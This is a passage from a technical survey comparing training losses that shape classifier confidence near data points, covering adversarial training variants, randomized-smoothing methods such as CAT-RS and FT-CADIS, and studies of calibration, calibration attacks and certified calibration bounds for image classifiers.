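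Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on adversarial examples that challenge both. The verifier learns the true labels of these examples, whereas CCAT would use nearly uniform targets. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the class the classifier chose. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each detector directly, and the verifier did substantially better than softmax confidence under L-infinity attacks. But on CIFAR-10, with a threshold that rejected 5.6% of clean images, it still accepted about 57% of successful adversarial examples within 8/255. Like CCAT, the verifier had trained only on L-infinity changes, and it accepted about 96% under an L2 attack with a limit of 3, which allows larger changes overall.

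## Which other losses shape confidence around training points?

Designing a loss of this kind means choosing where to put the extra training points, what target to give them, and whether the true class should still be the most probable there. SmoothMix trains on points partway toward a distant adversarial example and keeps the leading class most probable, while CCAT trains on the adversarial examples themselves and gradually changes the target to a uniform distribution. Other methods combine these choices differently, and their results help separate the effect of a softer target from that of searching for difficult points.

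### Equal probabilities around noise images

Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) puts its extra points far from any photograph. Hein and colleagues designed it to stop networks from being confident about images unlike anything in the training set. Half of each batch consists of ordinary labelled images and the other half of noise images. To make the noise images, they shuffled the pixels of training images or drew every pixel at random, then blurred the result and restored its contrast. For each noise image z, training searches within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 for the point u where the network is most confident. With p_max for the softmax confidence, the loss is

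average of −log p_y(x) over training images + average of [max over ‖u − z‖ ≤ 0.3 of log p_max(u)] over noise images

A noise image has no true class, so no class needs to stay the most probable. ACET's second term is lowest when all classes are equally probable, as is a cross-entropy with a uniform target, but their gradients differ. If a network with ten classes gives one of them a probability of 0.95, the gradient on that class's logit is 0.05 with ACET's term and 0.85 with the uniform target. At a probability of 0.3, the gradients are 0.7 and 0.2. ACET's gradient is therefore smallest where the network is most over-confident, which could be a handicap when fine-tuning a network that is already highly confident.

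Hein and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. On CIFAR-10, their method reduced average confidence at the worst points near new noise images from 1.000 to 0.112, while test error went from 8.87% to 8.44%. The search was necessary, because a version that trained on the noise images without searching around them had a confidence of 0.100 on new noise images but 0.985 at the worst points nearby.

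The effect spread to some real images. When Hein and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 network photographs of house numbers, its average confidence was 0.263 after ACET training and 0.800 after ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like CIFAR-10's, it was 0.764 with either method. ACET therefore helps reject images that look nothing like the training data, but training near the training photographs is a more direct way to change predictions there.

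### Mixing adversarial examples

Interpolated adversarial training keeps the full class labels but places points between images. Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, apply mixup twice in each step, once to pairs of clean images and once to pairs of their adversarial examples, and average the two losses:

L = ½ × [mixup loss on clean images] + ½ × [mixup loss on adversarial examples]

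As in ordinary mixup, the target assigns the most probability to the nearer image's class and the rest to the other image's class, instead of spreading the rest equally over all classes.

Lamb and colleagues aim to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. They argue that mixup enlarges the training set and encourages simpler internal features. To test whether the features are simpler, they froze the features of trained networks and measured how well a small network on top could memorise random labels for 10,000 images. It reached 97.0% on features from adversarial training and 71.0% on features from a version of their method that mixes hidden layers as well as pixels. Features that make random labels harder to memorise contain less irrelevant detail, but this alone doesn't show that they caused the better accuracy.

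On CIFAR-10, the method cut clean error from 12.32% to 6.45%, compared with 4.43% for ordinary training. Error under a 20-step attack within 8/255 stayed at 54.9%. On SVHN, mixing only pixels gave a slightly lower error than adversarial training under a 7-step attack (45.7% against 47.0%) but a higher one under a 20-step attack (58.4% against 53.5%). Mixing hidden layers as well lowered the 20-step error to 52.8%.

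Adversarial vertex mixup, or AVmixup, is much closer to SmoothMix, although it appeared a year earlier and has no connection with randomized smoothing. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, find an adversarial change δ and extend it by a factor γ to reach a point they call the vertex. They then draw a number α uniformly between 0 and 1 and train with cross-entropy on

x_mix = α·x + (1 − α)·(x + γδ)

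y_mix = α·φ(y, λ₁) + (1 − α)·φ(y, λ₂)

where φ(y, λ) gives the true class a probability of λ and divides the rest equally among the other classes. On CIFAR-10 they set γ = 2, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1. With ten classes, a probability of 0.1 for the true class makes the target at the vertex exactly uniform.

The target therefore fades from the true label at the clean image to equal probabilities at twice the adversarial change. At the adversarial example, halfway along, the true class gets 0.55 and every other class 0.05. Unlike SmoothMix, AVmixup trains on the whole line and starts from the true label, so the model's mistakes on the clean image don't affect the targets.

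Lee and colleagues use softer labels to counter a form of overfitting. Suppose many features of an image each weakly predict its class. In a limited training set, some look more reliable than they are. Adversarial training puts its weight on the features that look reliable and drives the weights of the others to zero, although some of those would help on new images. Lee and colleagues prove this for a simple linear model and argue that soft labels keep the weights from reaching zero. As evidence from a real network, they show that adversarial training's accuracy on attacked validation images started to fall after about 40,000 of 80,000 steps, while AVmixup's kept rising. They also cut the learning rate at 40,000 steps, which may partly explain the timing.

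The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255. The two attacks take the same kind of steps, but one increases the cross-entropy and the other increases the largest wrong-class logit relative to the true-class logit.

| Training | Clean | Cross-entropy attack | Logit attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.9% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| With label smoothing (0.8 for the true class) | 87.3% | 50.9% | 50.6% |
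| AVmixup | 93.2% | 58.2% | 53.6% |

AVmixup's lead over adversarial training falls from 11.9 points to 6.3 under a different attack. Ordinary label smoothing, without mixing, accounts for about half of that smaller lead. Lee and colleagues, who proposed AVmixup, warn that it may not withstand attacks unlike those used in training.

They also combined AVmixup with a method that generates more varied adversarial examples, and reached 82.3% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack. The best targets for this combination gave the true class 0.5 at the clean image and 0.7 at the adversarial end, so the network learned to be more confident after the attack than before it. This can send a gradient search in the wrong direction. Accuracy fell to 71.9% under the logit attack, and to 69.5% when that attack took 100 steps. Given CCAT's results under stronger searches, even these lower figures need an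 independent test.

### When the altered image may no longer fit its label

AVmixup softens the label in case it is too strict, whereas *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) shrinks the change to the image so that the label still fits. "Calibrated" here refers to adjusting the change, not to calibrated probabilities. The paper starts from the observation that some adversarial examples within ε really have changed class. Training on those with the old label means training on wrong labels, and a larger ε produces more of them.

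Their method multiplies each entry of the adversarial change δ by a number between 0 and 1. A second network chooses these numbers, which form a mask M, and the classifier's loss is

(1 − p_y(x)) × [−log p_y(x)] + β × KL(P(x + M·δ) ‖ P(x))

P is the network's probabilities over all classes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. The target near the image is therefore the network's own prediction on the clean image, so the same class should lead on both the clean and altered images. The factor in front of the first term reduces the reward for extreme confidence. At a true-class probability of 0.9, it lowers that term from 0.105 to 0.011.

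Ideally, the mask would keep as much of the change as possible without altering what the image shows. Nobody can compute that, so the mask network is trained to meet two other conditions. The classifier's prediction on the masked image should resemble its prediction on the full adversarial example, and should give the true class a high probability. A weight β₁ sets the importance of the second condition. The method therefore relies on the classifier to detect whether the object is still there. If a change that no person would notice fools the classifier, the mask may remove the part of the change that the classifier needs to be trained on.

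The results fit that concern. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet and ε = 8/255, a low β₁ of 0.05 raised clean accuracy from 83.0% to 84.1% and accuracy under a 100-step attack from 51.9% to 54.9%. Accuracy under the logit attack did not improve (50.8% against 50.9%). With β₁ = 0.3, clean accuracy rose to 88.0%, but accuracy under the logit attack fell to 47.8%. The main benefit is being able to choose the balance between clean and robust accuracy, with a modest improvement against some attacks.

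Annealing self-distillation, which Wu, Wang and Chen presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, changes the label instead of the image. It trains on full adversarial examples. To make the targets, it keeps a running average of the network's weights as a "teacher", applies the teacher to the clean image, and divides the teacher's logits by a temperature to soften the prediction. It then mixes in enough of the true label to give the true class the highest probability, even if the teacher is wrong. The temperature falls during training, so the targets become sharper as the teacher becomes more reliable. A clear photograph gets a more confident target than an ambiguous one, whereas label smoothing gives both the same confidence.

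### CAT-RS: a different loss for easy and hard images

In 2022, Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin, who co-wrote SmoothMix, proposed another training method for randomized smoothing, CAT-RS, with Seojin Kim. CAT-RS drops the distant adversarial example. It trains only on noisy copies of the clean image and points close to those copies, and its loss depends on how many copies the network already classifies correctly.

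For each image, Jeong, Kim and Shin draw M = 4 noisy copies and compute the share p̂ that the network gets right, a rough estimate of the smoothed confidence in the true class. They then draw a number K from a binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p̂, and replace it by 1 if it comes out as 0. The part of the loss that applies to every image uses only the K copies with the smallest cross-entropy:

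L_low = (1/M) × [sum of the K smallest values of −log p_y(x + δ)]

Suppose the four copies give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.05, and the network classifies only the first two correctly. In ordinary noise training, the gradients on the true class's logit are −0.1, −0.3, −0.7 and −0.95, so the two hardest copies account for 80% of the total. With p̂ = 0.5, K is 2 on average, and when it is exactly 2 the loss leaves those two copies out. Leaving them out is meant to keep the network from memorising the noise. Because K is random, the loss sometimes includes the hard copies, which gives the network some chance to learn them.

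Easy images have the opposite problem. If the network misclassifies one noisy copy in 1,000, four copies in each of 150 passes through the data make 600 copies, and training will probably never include a mistake. Yet the last few mistakes have a large effect on the certified radius. CAT-RS therefore searches for them. It moves each noise pattern δ by up to ε = 1.0 to find the worst nearby pattern δ*, and trains on the worst of the four:

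L_high = max over the copies of [max over ‖δ* − δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(F(x + δ*), ŷ)]

The limit of 1.0 is small compared with the length of the noise. The target ŷ comes from a separate classifier trained on noisy images. If that classifier assigns 9,500 of 10,000 noisy copies to "cat", the target for "cat" is 0.95. The target is softer for images that are harder to classify, but it doesn't get softer with distance from the image.

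The full loss is

L = L_low + λ × [1 if K = M, 0 if not] × L_high

When the network classifies all four copies correctly, K always equals 4, so the worst-case term applies. K also equals 4 in 32% of draws when the network gets three copies right, and in 6% when it gets two right. The worst-case term therefore applies mostly, but not only, to images that the network classifies correctly in all four copies.

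On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, CAT-RS reached an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.757, compared with 0.737 for SmoothMix. Its certified accuracy was 0.5 to 1.4 points higher at every radius reported. Over five training runs, with 2,000 test images, the mean ACR was 0.753 (standard deviation 0.003) for CAT-RS and 0.736 (0.006) for SmoothMix, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These SmoothMix results use its one-step adversary. Without it, SmoothMix has a lower ACR (0.715) but better clean accuracy than CAT-RS, 65.0% against 62.3%. At σ = 1.0, CAT-RS has a higher ACR than SmoothMix, 0.815 against 0.773, but lower certified accuracy at radii up to 0.5.

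Training times are similar. When both used four noisy copies, CAT-RS took 25.3 hours to train on one graphics card and SmoothMix took 33.3. SmoothMix with two copies took 12.5 hours, and its average certified radius was within 0.009 of CAT-RS's at σ = 0.25.

Jeong, Kim and Shin also removed parts of the loss one at a time, using a smaller network and 1,000 test images at σ = 0.5:

| Loss | ACR | Clean accuracy | r = 1.5 |
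|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 0.523 | 66.2% | 7.9% |
| Easiest copies only | 0.508 | 67.0% | 7.6% |
| Noise training + worst-case noise for every image | 0.694 | 62.4% | 22.5% |
| Easiest copies + worst-case noise for every image | 0.706 | 59.7% | 23.6% |
| Full CAT-RS | 0.710 | 57.7% | 25.3% |

The worst-case search accounts for about nine tenths of the gain in ACR. Treating easy and hard images differently adds only 0.016 to ACR and lowers clean accuracy by 4.7 points. This counts against the claim that CAT-RS protects accuracy on low-confidence images, and it fits Sun and colleagues' finding that easy images dominate its gradients.

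CAT-RS is also relevant to the explanation behind SmoothMix, because it produces larger certified radii without training anywhere near a distant, confidently wrong point. Confidence at such points may still fall as a side effect, but a high ACR doesn't require lowering it directly.

### FT-CADIS: leaving out images that the denoiser has changed

When the noise is heavy, the denoiser in denoised smoothing may fill in details from another class. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) call such images hallucinated and avoid training on them with the original label.

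Their method, FT-CADIS, starts with a classifier that someone has already trained on clean photographs. For each training image, it makes M noisy copies, denoises them, and keeps those that the classifier still assigns to the true class. If there are none, it keeps the one with the highest true-class logit. The loss is

L = (1/M) × [sum of −log p_y over the kept images] + λ × [1 if all M images were kept, 0 if not] × L_adv

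L_adv trains on the worst point that a search can find near any of the M denoised images, using the classifier's average prediction over all M as the target. The term applies only when the classifier ranks the true class first for every denoised image, so the average also ranks it first. FT-CADIS makes this selection without the random draw used in CAT-RS, because a pretrained classifier can recognise the true class from the start. It repeats the selection at every training step as the classifier adapts to denoised images.

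On ImageNet, FT-CADIS certified 39.4% of images at a radius of 2.0, compared with 29.5% for the best earlier denoised classifier. Its classifier was less than a third of the size, and fine-tuning changed only 1% of its parameters. The later method of Hedayatnia and colleagues certified about as many images as FT-CADIS. On CIFAR-10, FT-CADIS certified more images than CAT-RS at radii up to 1.0, but fewer at 1.5 (23.5% compared with 27.1%).

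Selection matters much more here than in CAT-RS. In Jang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the full method had an ACR of 0.784 and a clean accuracy of 48.1%. Applying the worst-case term to every image reduced these to 0.374 and 11.2%. A classifier that gives the same answer to every image would have an ACR of about 0.38 at this noise level, so training had evidently collapsed. Keeping the worst-case condition but using all denoised images in the first term lowered ACR to 0.726 and raised clean accuracy to 52.4%.

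FT-CADIS's selection rule counts an image as hallucinated whenever the classifier gets it wrong, so it also discards images that still show the right object but that the classifier hasn't learned to recognise. Some of these were evidently worth training on, since including them raised clean accuracy by more than four points.

### How much does a softer target add?

Unlike the SmoothMix paper, the CAT-RS and FT-CADIS experiments test the effect of changing only the target. In CAT-RS, when Jeong, Kim and Shin replaced the soft target in the worst-case term with the true label, ACR fell from 0.710 to 0.701. Using the network's own average prediction gave 0.694. In FT-CADIS at σ = 0.5, the true label gave 0.802 and the soft target 0.806. With 1,000 test images in each experiment, differences this small may be due to chance. For these two methods, finding difficult points matters far more than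 softening their labels.

None of these experiments tests softer targets at SmoothMix's distances, so they don't show whether such targets matter there. SmoothMix's search can go 8σ from the image, whereas CAT-RS moves each noisy copy by at most 1.0, a distance at which the true label is usually still right. Softer targets should matter more as the label becomes doubtful.

The table sets out the choices each method makes for its extra points.

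| Method | Where the points lie | Target | Does the true class lead in the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothMix | Nearer half of a line to a distant adversarial example | Average clean prediction mixed with uniform | If it leads at the clean image |
| CCAT | Adversarial examples within ε | True label fading to uniform | Yes, until distance ε |
| ACET | Worst points near noise images | Uniform | There is no true class |
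| Interpolated adversarial training | Between two images or their adversarial examples | Mixed true labels | The nearer image's class leads |
| AVmixup (CIFAR-10) | Line to twice the adversarial change | True label fading to uniform | Yes, until the far end |
| Calibrated adversarial training | Adversarial examples with a reduced change | Clean prediction | If it leads at the clean image |
| Annealing self-distillation | Adversarial examples within ε | Softened teacher prediction mixed with true label | Yes |
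| CAT-RS | Noisy copies and worst-case noise nearby | True label; another classifier's vote shares for worst-case noise | Usually |
| FT-CADIS | Denoised copies and worst points nearby | True label; average prediction for worst points | Yes |

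## Does lower confidence near the data make a model better calibrated?

Lower confidence improves calibration only where confidence exceeds accuracy. Near a correctly classified image, whether it helps therefore depends on which nearby points one counts. A search for mistakes returns only points that the network gets wrong, where low confidence is appropriate. But most small changes to the image leave the predicted class correct, and a network with low confidence at those points is under-confident.

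### Two meanings of "calibrated"

In the statistical sense, calibration means that confidence matches accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.6 and gets 90% of them right. It is never over-confident, but its ECE is 0.30 because its confidence is that far below its accuracy. A hospital that used this classifier and sent every prediction with confidence below 0.7 to a doctor would send all of them, although 90% were correct.

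SmoothMix and CCAT are "confidence-calibrated" in the different sense that their losses lower confidence at chosen points. Neither method's main evaluation uses ECE. Jeong and colleagues report certified accuracy and average certified radius, and acknowledge that their work deals only with over-confidence. Stutz and colleagues report the errors that remain after rejection. For a rejection threshold to work, scores must be lower for mistakes than for correct answers, but they don't have to match accuracy.

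CCAT's target confidences can be far from the network's accuracy. If its search ends a tenth of the way to ε, the target for the true class is 0.41. On CIFAR-10, a tenth of ε is a change of 0.003 per entry, less than one brightness step, so the picture still shows the same object. A network that met this target and classified 90% of such images correctly would be under-confident by 0.49.

For SmoothMix, the answer also depends on whether one measures the softmax confidence or the smoothed confidence, which is the share of noisy copies that vote for a class. In the earlier example, the softmax target for the true class falls from 0.80 at the clean image to 0.45 at the halfway point. If the network is usually right at the halfway point, its softmax confidence there is too low. But each noisy copy there still counts as a full vote for the true class, so the vote share can be close to 1 and can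 be too high.

### Easily attacked images have the worst calibration

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks are worst calibrated on the images that are easiest to attack. They trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each clean test image, they searched for the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that altered the prediction. They then sorted the images by that distance into ten equal groups.

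Average confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest for the images that were easiest to attack and close to zero for the hardest. ImageNet was a partial exception because its most easily attacked group was fairly well calibrated.

This pattern follows partly from arithmetic. Confidence can exceed accuracy by at most one percentage point in a group with 99% accuracy, but by up to 30 points in a group with 70% accuracy. Easily attacked images lie near a border between classes, where networks make more mistakes, so confidence can exceed accuracy by more on these images. They are still where a correction would help most.

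Qin and colleagues built a training method on it, adversarial-robustness-based adaptive label smoothing (AR-AdaLS). It ranks the training images by how easy they are to attack and divides them into ten groups, each with its own soft target. The target for the true class starts at 1. After each pass through the data, the method compares confidence with accuracy on the matching group of held-out images and updates

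new target = old target − α × (confidence − accuracy)

The remaining probability goes equally to the other classes. With α = 0.1, a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.75, the target falls from 1 to 0.99. It keeps falling while confidence exceeds accuracy, and rises again if confidence drops below accuracy. AR-AdaLS trains only on clean images and uses the attack only to sort them.

Qin and colleagues compared it with other methods, including CCAT, on one type of network. The table gives ECE on clean test images, in per cent. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's logits by a constant T fitted on held-out images.

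| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary training, then temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| CCAT | 2.37 | 7.95 |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 |
| AR-AdaLS with a single group | 1.23 | 2.65 |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.64 | 2.27 |
| Mixup | 0.78 | 1.69 |

CCAT hardly changed the ECE on CIFAR-10 and increased it on CIFAR-100. The figures don't show whether the model was over- or under-confident on CIFAR-100. Low confidence on adversarial examples did not lead to good calibration on clean images, and temperature scaling gave better calibration without retraining.

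Sorting images by how easily they can be attacked helped most on images with corruptions such as noise and blur. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average ECE was 16.7% for ordinary training, 9.6% for the single-group version, 6.4% for AR-AdaLS and 6.5% for an ensemble of five ordinary networks. On ImageNet, the ensemble had a lower ECE than AR-AdaLS, 4.2% compared with 6.9%. These results favour softening labels only where needed, by an amount based on the measured gap between confidence and accuracy.

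### Robust models are less confident and less accurate

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. Most of the models classified CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The robust networks were generally less confident, both on clean images and under attack. When a gradient-based attack altered the images, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks became more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

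Grabinski and colleagues define over-confidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions, and under-confidence as the average of one minus the confidence on correct ones. By this definition, the classifier in the opening example has an over-confidence of 0.6, although its confidence is always too low. Any network can reduce the figure by becoming less confident in everything. The two quantities have to be weighted by how often each case occurs:

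average confidence − accuracy = over-confidence × share wrong − under-confidence × share right

For the example, this gives 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.30.

Four of the CIFAR-10 networks had much lower confidence than the rest, but they were not necessarily better calibrated, because their confidence was low on correct and incorrect predictions alike. They came from two unusual designs, each trained with and without adversarial examples. One design normalises its features and weights, and the other combines three networks.

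Grabinski and colleagues also report an average ECE of 0.67 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on clean images and 0.19 for robust ones. The first figure can't be an ordinary ECE, because a network that gets 95% of images right and is over-confident throughout can't have an ECE above 0.05. Their formula has an adjustable exponent, and a very large exponent would give the largest gap in any bin instead of the average, which might explain the high numbers. In their discussion of earlier work, they write that adversarially trained models are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

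By contrast, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison of 326 ImageNet models. Where a model had both an adversarially trained and an ordinary version, the adversarially trained one tended to have higher calibration error. The paper describes this only as a trend and leaves it out of its summary of what adversarial training changes.

Both findings can be true, because adversarial training lowers accuracy as well as confidence. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) measured signed calibration error on CIFAR-10. Adding this error to the accuracy gives the average confidence. In the table, "L" is a limit on how fast the logits can change with the input. The last column gives accuracy under a strong collection of attacks within an L2 distance of 0.5.

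| Training | Clean accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 97.7% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| Label smoothing | 93.1% | 88.3% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Focal loss | 93.1% | 94.7% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 94.6% | 7.7% | 61.9% |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 40.1% | 23.0% | 47.5% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 88.2% | 1.6% | 41.9% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 94.1% | 5.5% | 32.8% |
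| LiST | 86.6% | 86.4% | 0.8% | 43.3% |

Robustness and good calibration do not guarantee each other. Adversarial training lowered average confidence by about 3 points but accuracy by 6, so the network became more over-confident even though its confidence fell. Focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently, produced good calibration but almost no robustness.

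Label smoothing reduced expected calibration error in Qin and colleagues' experiments but increased it here, by making the network under-confident. Qin and colleagues tried several smoothing strengths and kept the best one, which could explain the difference.

### Adjusting confidence in both directions

Local smoothness alone can cause under-confidence, as in the networks with a limit L. If the logits can't change faster than L, one class's lead over another can grow by at most √2·L per unit of L2 distance. With two classes and L = 1, an image at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary can have a lead of at most 1.41 and a confidence of at most 80%, however clear the image is. In the table, the network with L = 1 has an average confidence 23 points below its accuracy.

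Lipschitz scaling training (LiST) searches for the limit at which confidence and accuracy agree. After every pass through the data, it fits a temperature T on held-out images and updates

new L = old L / T

An over-confident network needs T above 1, which tightens the limit, while an under-confident one needs T below 1, which loosens it. For example, if L is 40 and T is 1.25, the new limit is 32. On CIFAR-10, Chiron and colleagues started four runs from different limits between 0.01 and 10, and all ended at about 35, within 3% of one another.

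Temperature scaling after training would also correct the average confidence, but it can't improve robustness. Dividing all the logits by T shrinks the lead and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same. Changing L during training, however, alters what the network learns. Requiring a larger lead during LiST training raised accuracy under attack from 43.3% to 53.0%. The ECE was still only 1.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 76.9%.

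LiST reached an ECE of 0.8% in the main comparison and 1.3% in a separate experiment with the same training-set size. Its ECE was 1.6% on CIFAR-100 and 2.1% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. All these figures are for clean images, so they don't show whether LiST is well calibrated under attack. LiST doesn't use uniform targets, but its main lesson for losses that do is that the correction must be able to reverse.

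### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can damage calibration without changing any predicted class. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) adapts two standard searches to do this, one that uses the network's gradients and one that only queries its outputs. One attack lowers confidence until the predicted class is barely ahead of the next, and another raises confidence toward 1. A third lowers it on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones, and a fourth gives each prediction a random confidence.

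The third is the most damaging in theory. With accuracy q and K classes, it can push the confidence of correct predictions down to almost 1/K and that of wrong ones up to 1, which gives

largest possible ECE = q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

For a ten-class classifier with 90% accuracy, this is 0.91, and the accuracy is still 90%.

Obadinma and colleagues tested convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-100, on a set of object photographs and on a set of German traffic signs. The attacks severely skewed the networks' confidence after a few queries. Existing defences and recalibration methods had significant limitations, and so did two defences designed for these attacks. One of those two trains the network on images from both the confidence-raising and the confidence-lowering attack. In Chiron and colleagues' comparison, its ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images was 8.3%, worse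 than with ordinary training, and almost all of its calibration error was over-confidence.

For an accurate classifier, lowering confidence harms calibration more than raising it does. At 90% accuracy with ten classes, raising every confidence to 1 gives an ECE of 0.10, while lowering every confidence to just above 0.1 gives 0.80. The other defence by Obadinma and colleagues therefore raises low confidences after training. Pushing predictions toward uniform helps the attacker, because the network already has low confidence close to each image.

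Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, tested this weakness. Their search looks for a small change that minimises

cross-entropy with the true label + 5 × cross-entropy with the uniform distribution

With ten classes, the minimum is at a probability of 0.25 for the true class and 0.083 for each of the others. SmoothMix and CCAT use the same kind of soft target, but here the search reaches it by changing the image while the network's weights stay fixed. In one example, the network's confidence on a photograph of a Samoyed dog started at 40.1%. An ordinary adversarial change of at most 0.03 per entry made the network predict "Eskimo dog" with 76% confidence, while an inverse change of the same size kept the prediction at "Samoyed" but lowered the confidence to 2.3%.

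On CIFAR-10, this attack produced a gap of 0.69 between the accuracy and the average confidence of an ordinary 18-layer ResNet. It hardly worked on networks other than the one used in the search. Cheng and colleagues then trained on the low-confidence images with their true labels, which is close to the reverse of CCAT. According to their plots, this gave the best resistance to the attack, and combining it with adversarial training preserved the robustness that adversarial training provides. Networks trained with CCAT were more vulnerable to the attack than ordinarily trained ones. But under a standard adversarial attack, CCAT had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy of all the methods, because both were low.

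The comparison of training methods is preliminary. Two of the manuscript's results tables are blank, and its formula for signed calibration error has the opposite sign from its explanation. But CCAT's targets would lead one to expect the reversal in its ranking, because near-uniform predictions are almost calibrated when the search keeps only mistakes and as under-confident as predictions can be when it keeps only correct predictions.

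### Bounds on calibration under attack

Attacks can only show that calibration fails, so some researchers have tried to prove limits on how badly it can fail. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) bounds the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). It starts from a classifier whose predicted class provably stays the same within some radius and whose confidence provably stays between a lower and an upper limit. The Brier score is highest when every correct prediction has the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong prediction has the highest.

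Suppose the confidence range is 0.6 to 0.95 for every image. A correct prediction then contributes at most (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and a wrong one at most 0.95² = 0.90. If a training loss lowered the range to between 0.2 and 0.5, these maximums would become 0.64 and 0.25. At 90% accuracy, the bound would rise from 0.23 to 0.60. The change would lower the bound only if the classifier got fewer than about 58% of the images right.

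Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, bound the calibration error separately in each confidence bin, for networks that have already finished training. Their bound for changes of up to an L2 distance R is

clean calibration error + sampling error + (steepest slope of the confidence in the bin) × R

The sampling error is about 0.04 for a bin with 1,000 images and 0.14 for one with 100. With a clean error of 0.05, 1,000 images, a slope of 1 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.19.

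They tested it on 11 medical image tasks with five kinds of change to the images, four of them adversarial, all at R = 0.1. When the test data resembled the calibration data, the measured error stayed within the bound in 90% to 99% of bins. Simpler estimates, which used the error measured on altered calibration images as the bound, held in fewer than half of the bins. When the test data came from a different distribution, the new bound held less often, in as few as 23% of bins for one network.

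The bounds were also loose, differing from the measured errors by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1. They are not strict guarantees either. Fillioux and colleagues estimate the slope from the gradient at the original image, and confidence may change faster a short distance away. The sampling term covers chance differences in accuracy but not mistakes that an attack causes.

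The last term of the bound nevertheless favours gradual changes in confidence over steep ones. In the running example, with σ = 0.5, SmoothMix's target for the true class falls by 0.35 over an L2 distance of 2. At that rate, moving the input by 0.1 would change confidence by about 0.02. CCAT's target on CIFAR-10 falls by 0.59 over the first tenth of ε, an L2 distance of at most 0.17, so moving the input by 0.1 could change confidence by about 0.36. These figures describe the targets, which trained networks may not follow closely.

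### When a push toward equal probabilities helps

A softer target improves calibration when a network's confidence exceeds its accuracy, and the size of that gap determines how soft the target should be. In Chiron and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary network's confidence was 4.7 points above its accuracy. Label smoothing lowered confidence by 9.4 points, leaving it 4.8 points below accuracy. AR-AdaLS and LiST avoid this by measuring the gap during training and reversing the correction when the gap changes sign. SmoothMix and CCAT set their targets by a point's distance from the image or its place on the line, without checking the accuracy there.

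Their targets are most likely to improve calibration where a change has removed the object or made the class unclear, as in some of Jeong and colleagues' distant CIFAR-10 images, because networks tend to be over-confident on such images. They are most likely to cause under-confidence where the object is intact and the network still recognises it. This is a particular risk for CCAT, whose target drops within the first brightness step, and for SmoothMix on ImageNet, where the search changes each entry by only about 0.02.

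Temperature scaling can't correct a network that is under-confident close to the images and over-confident in its mistakes farther out. A single temperature T moves every confidence in the same direction, so fixing the under-confidence would make the over-confidence worse.
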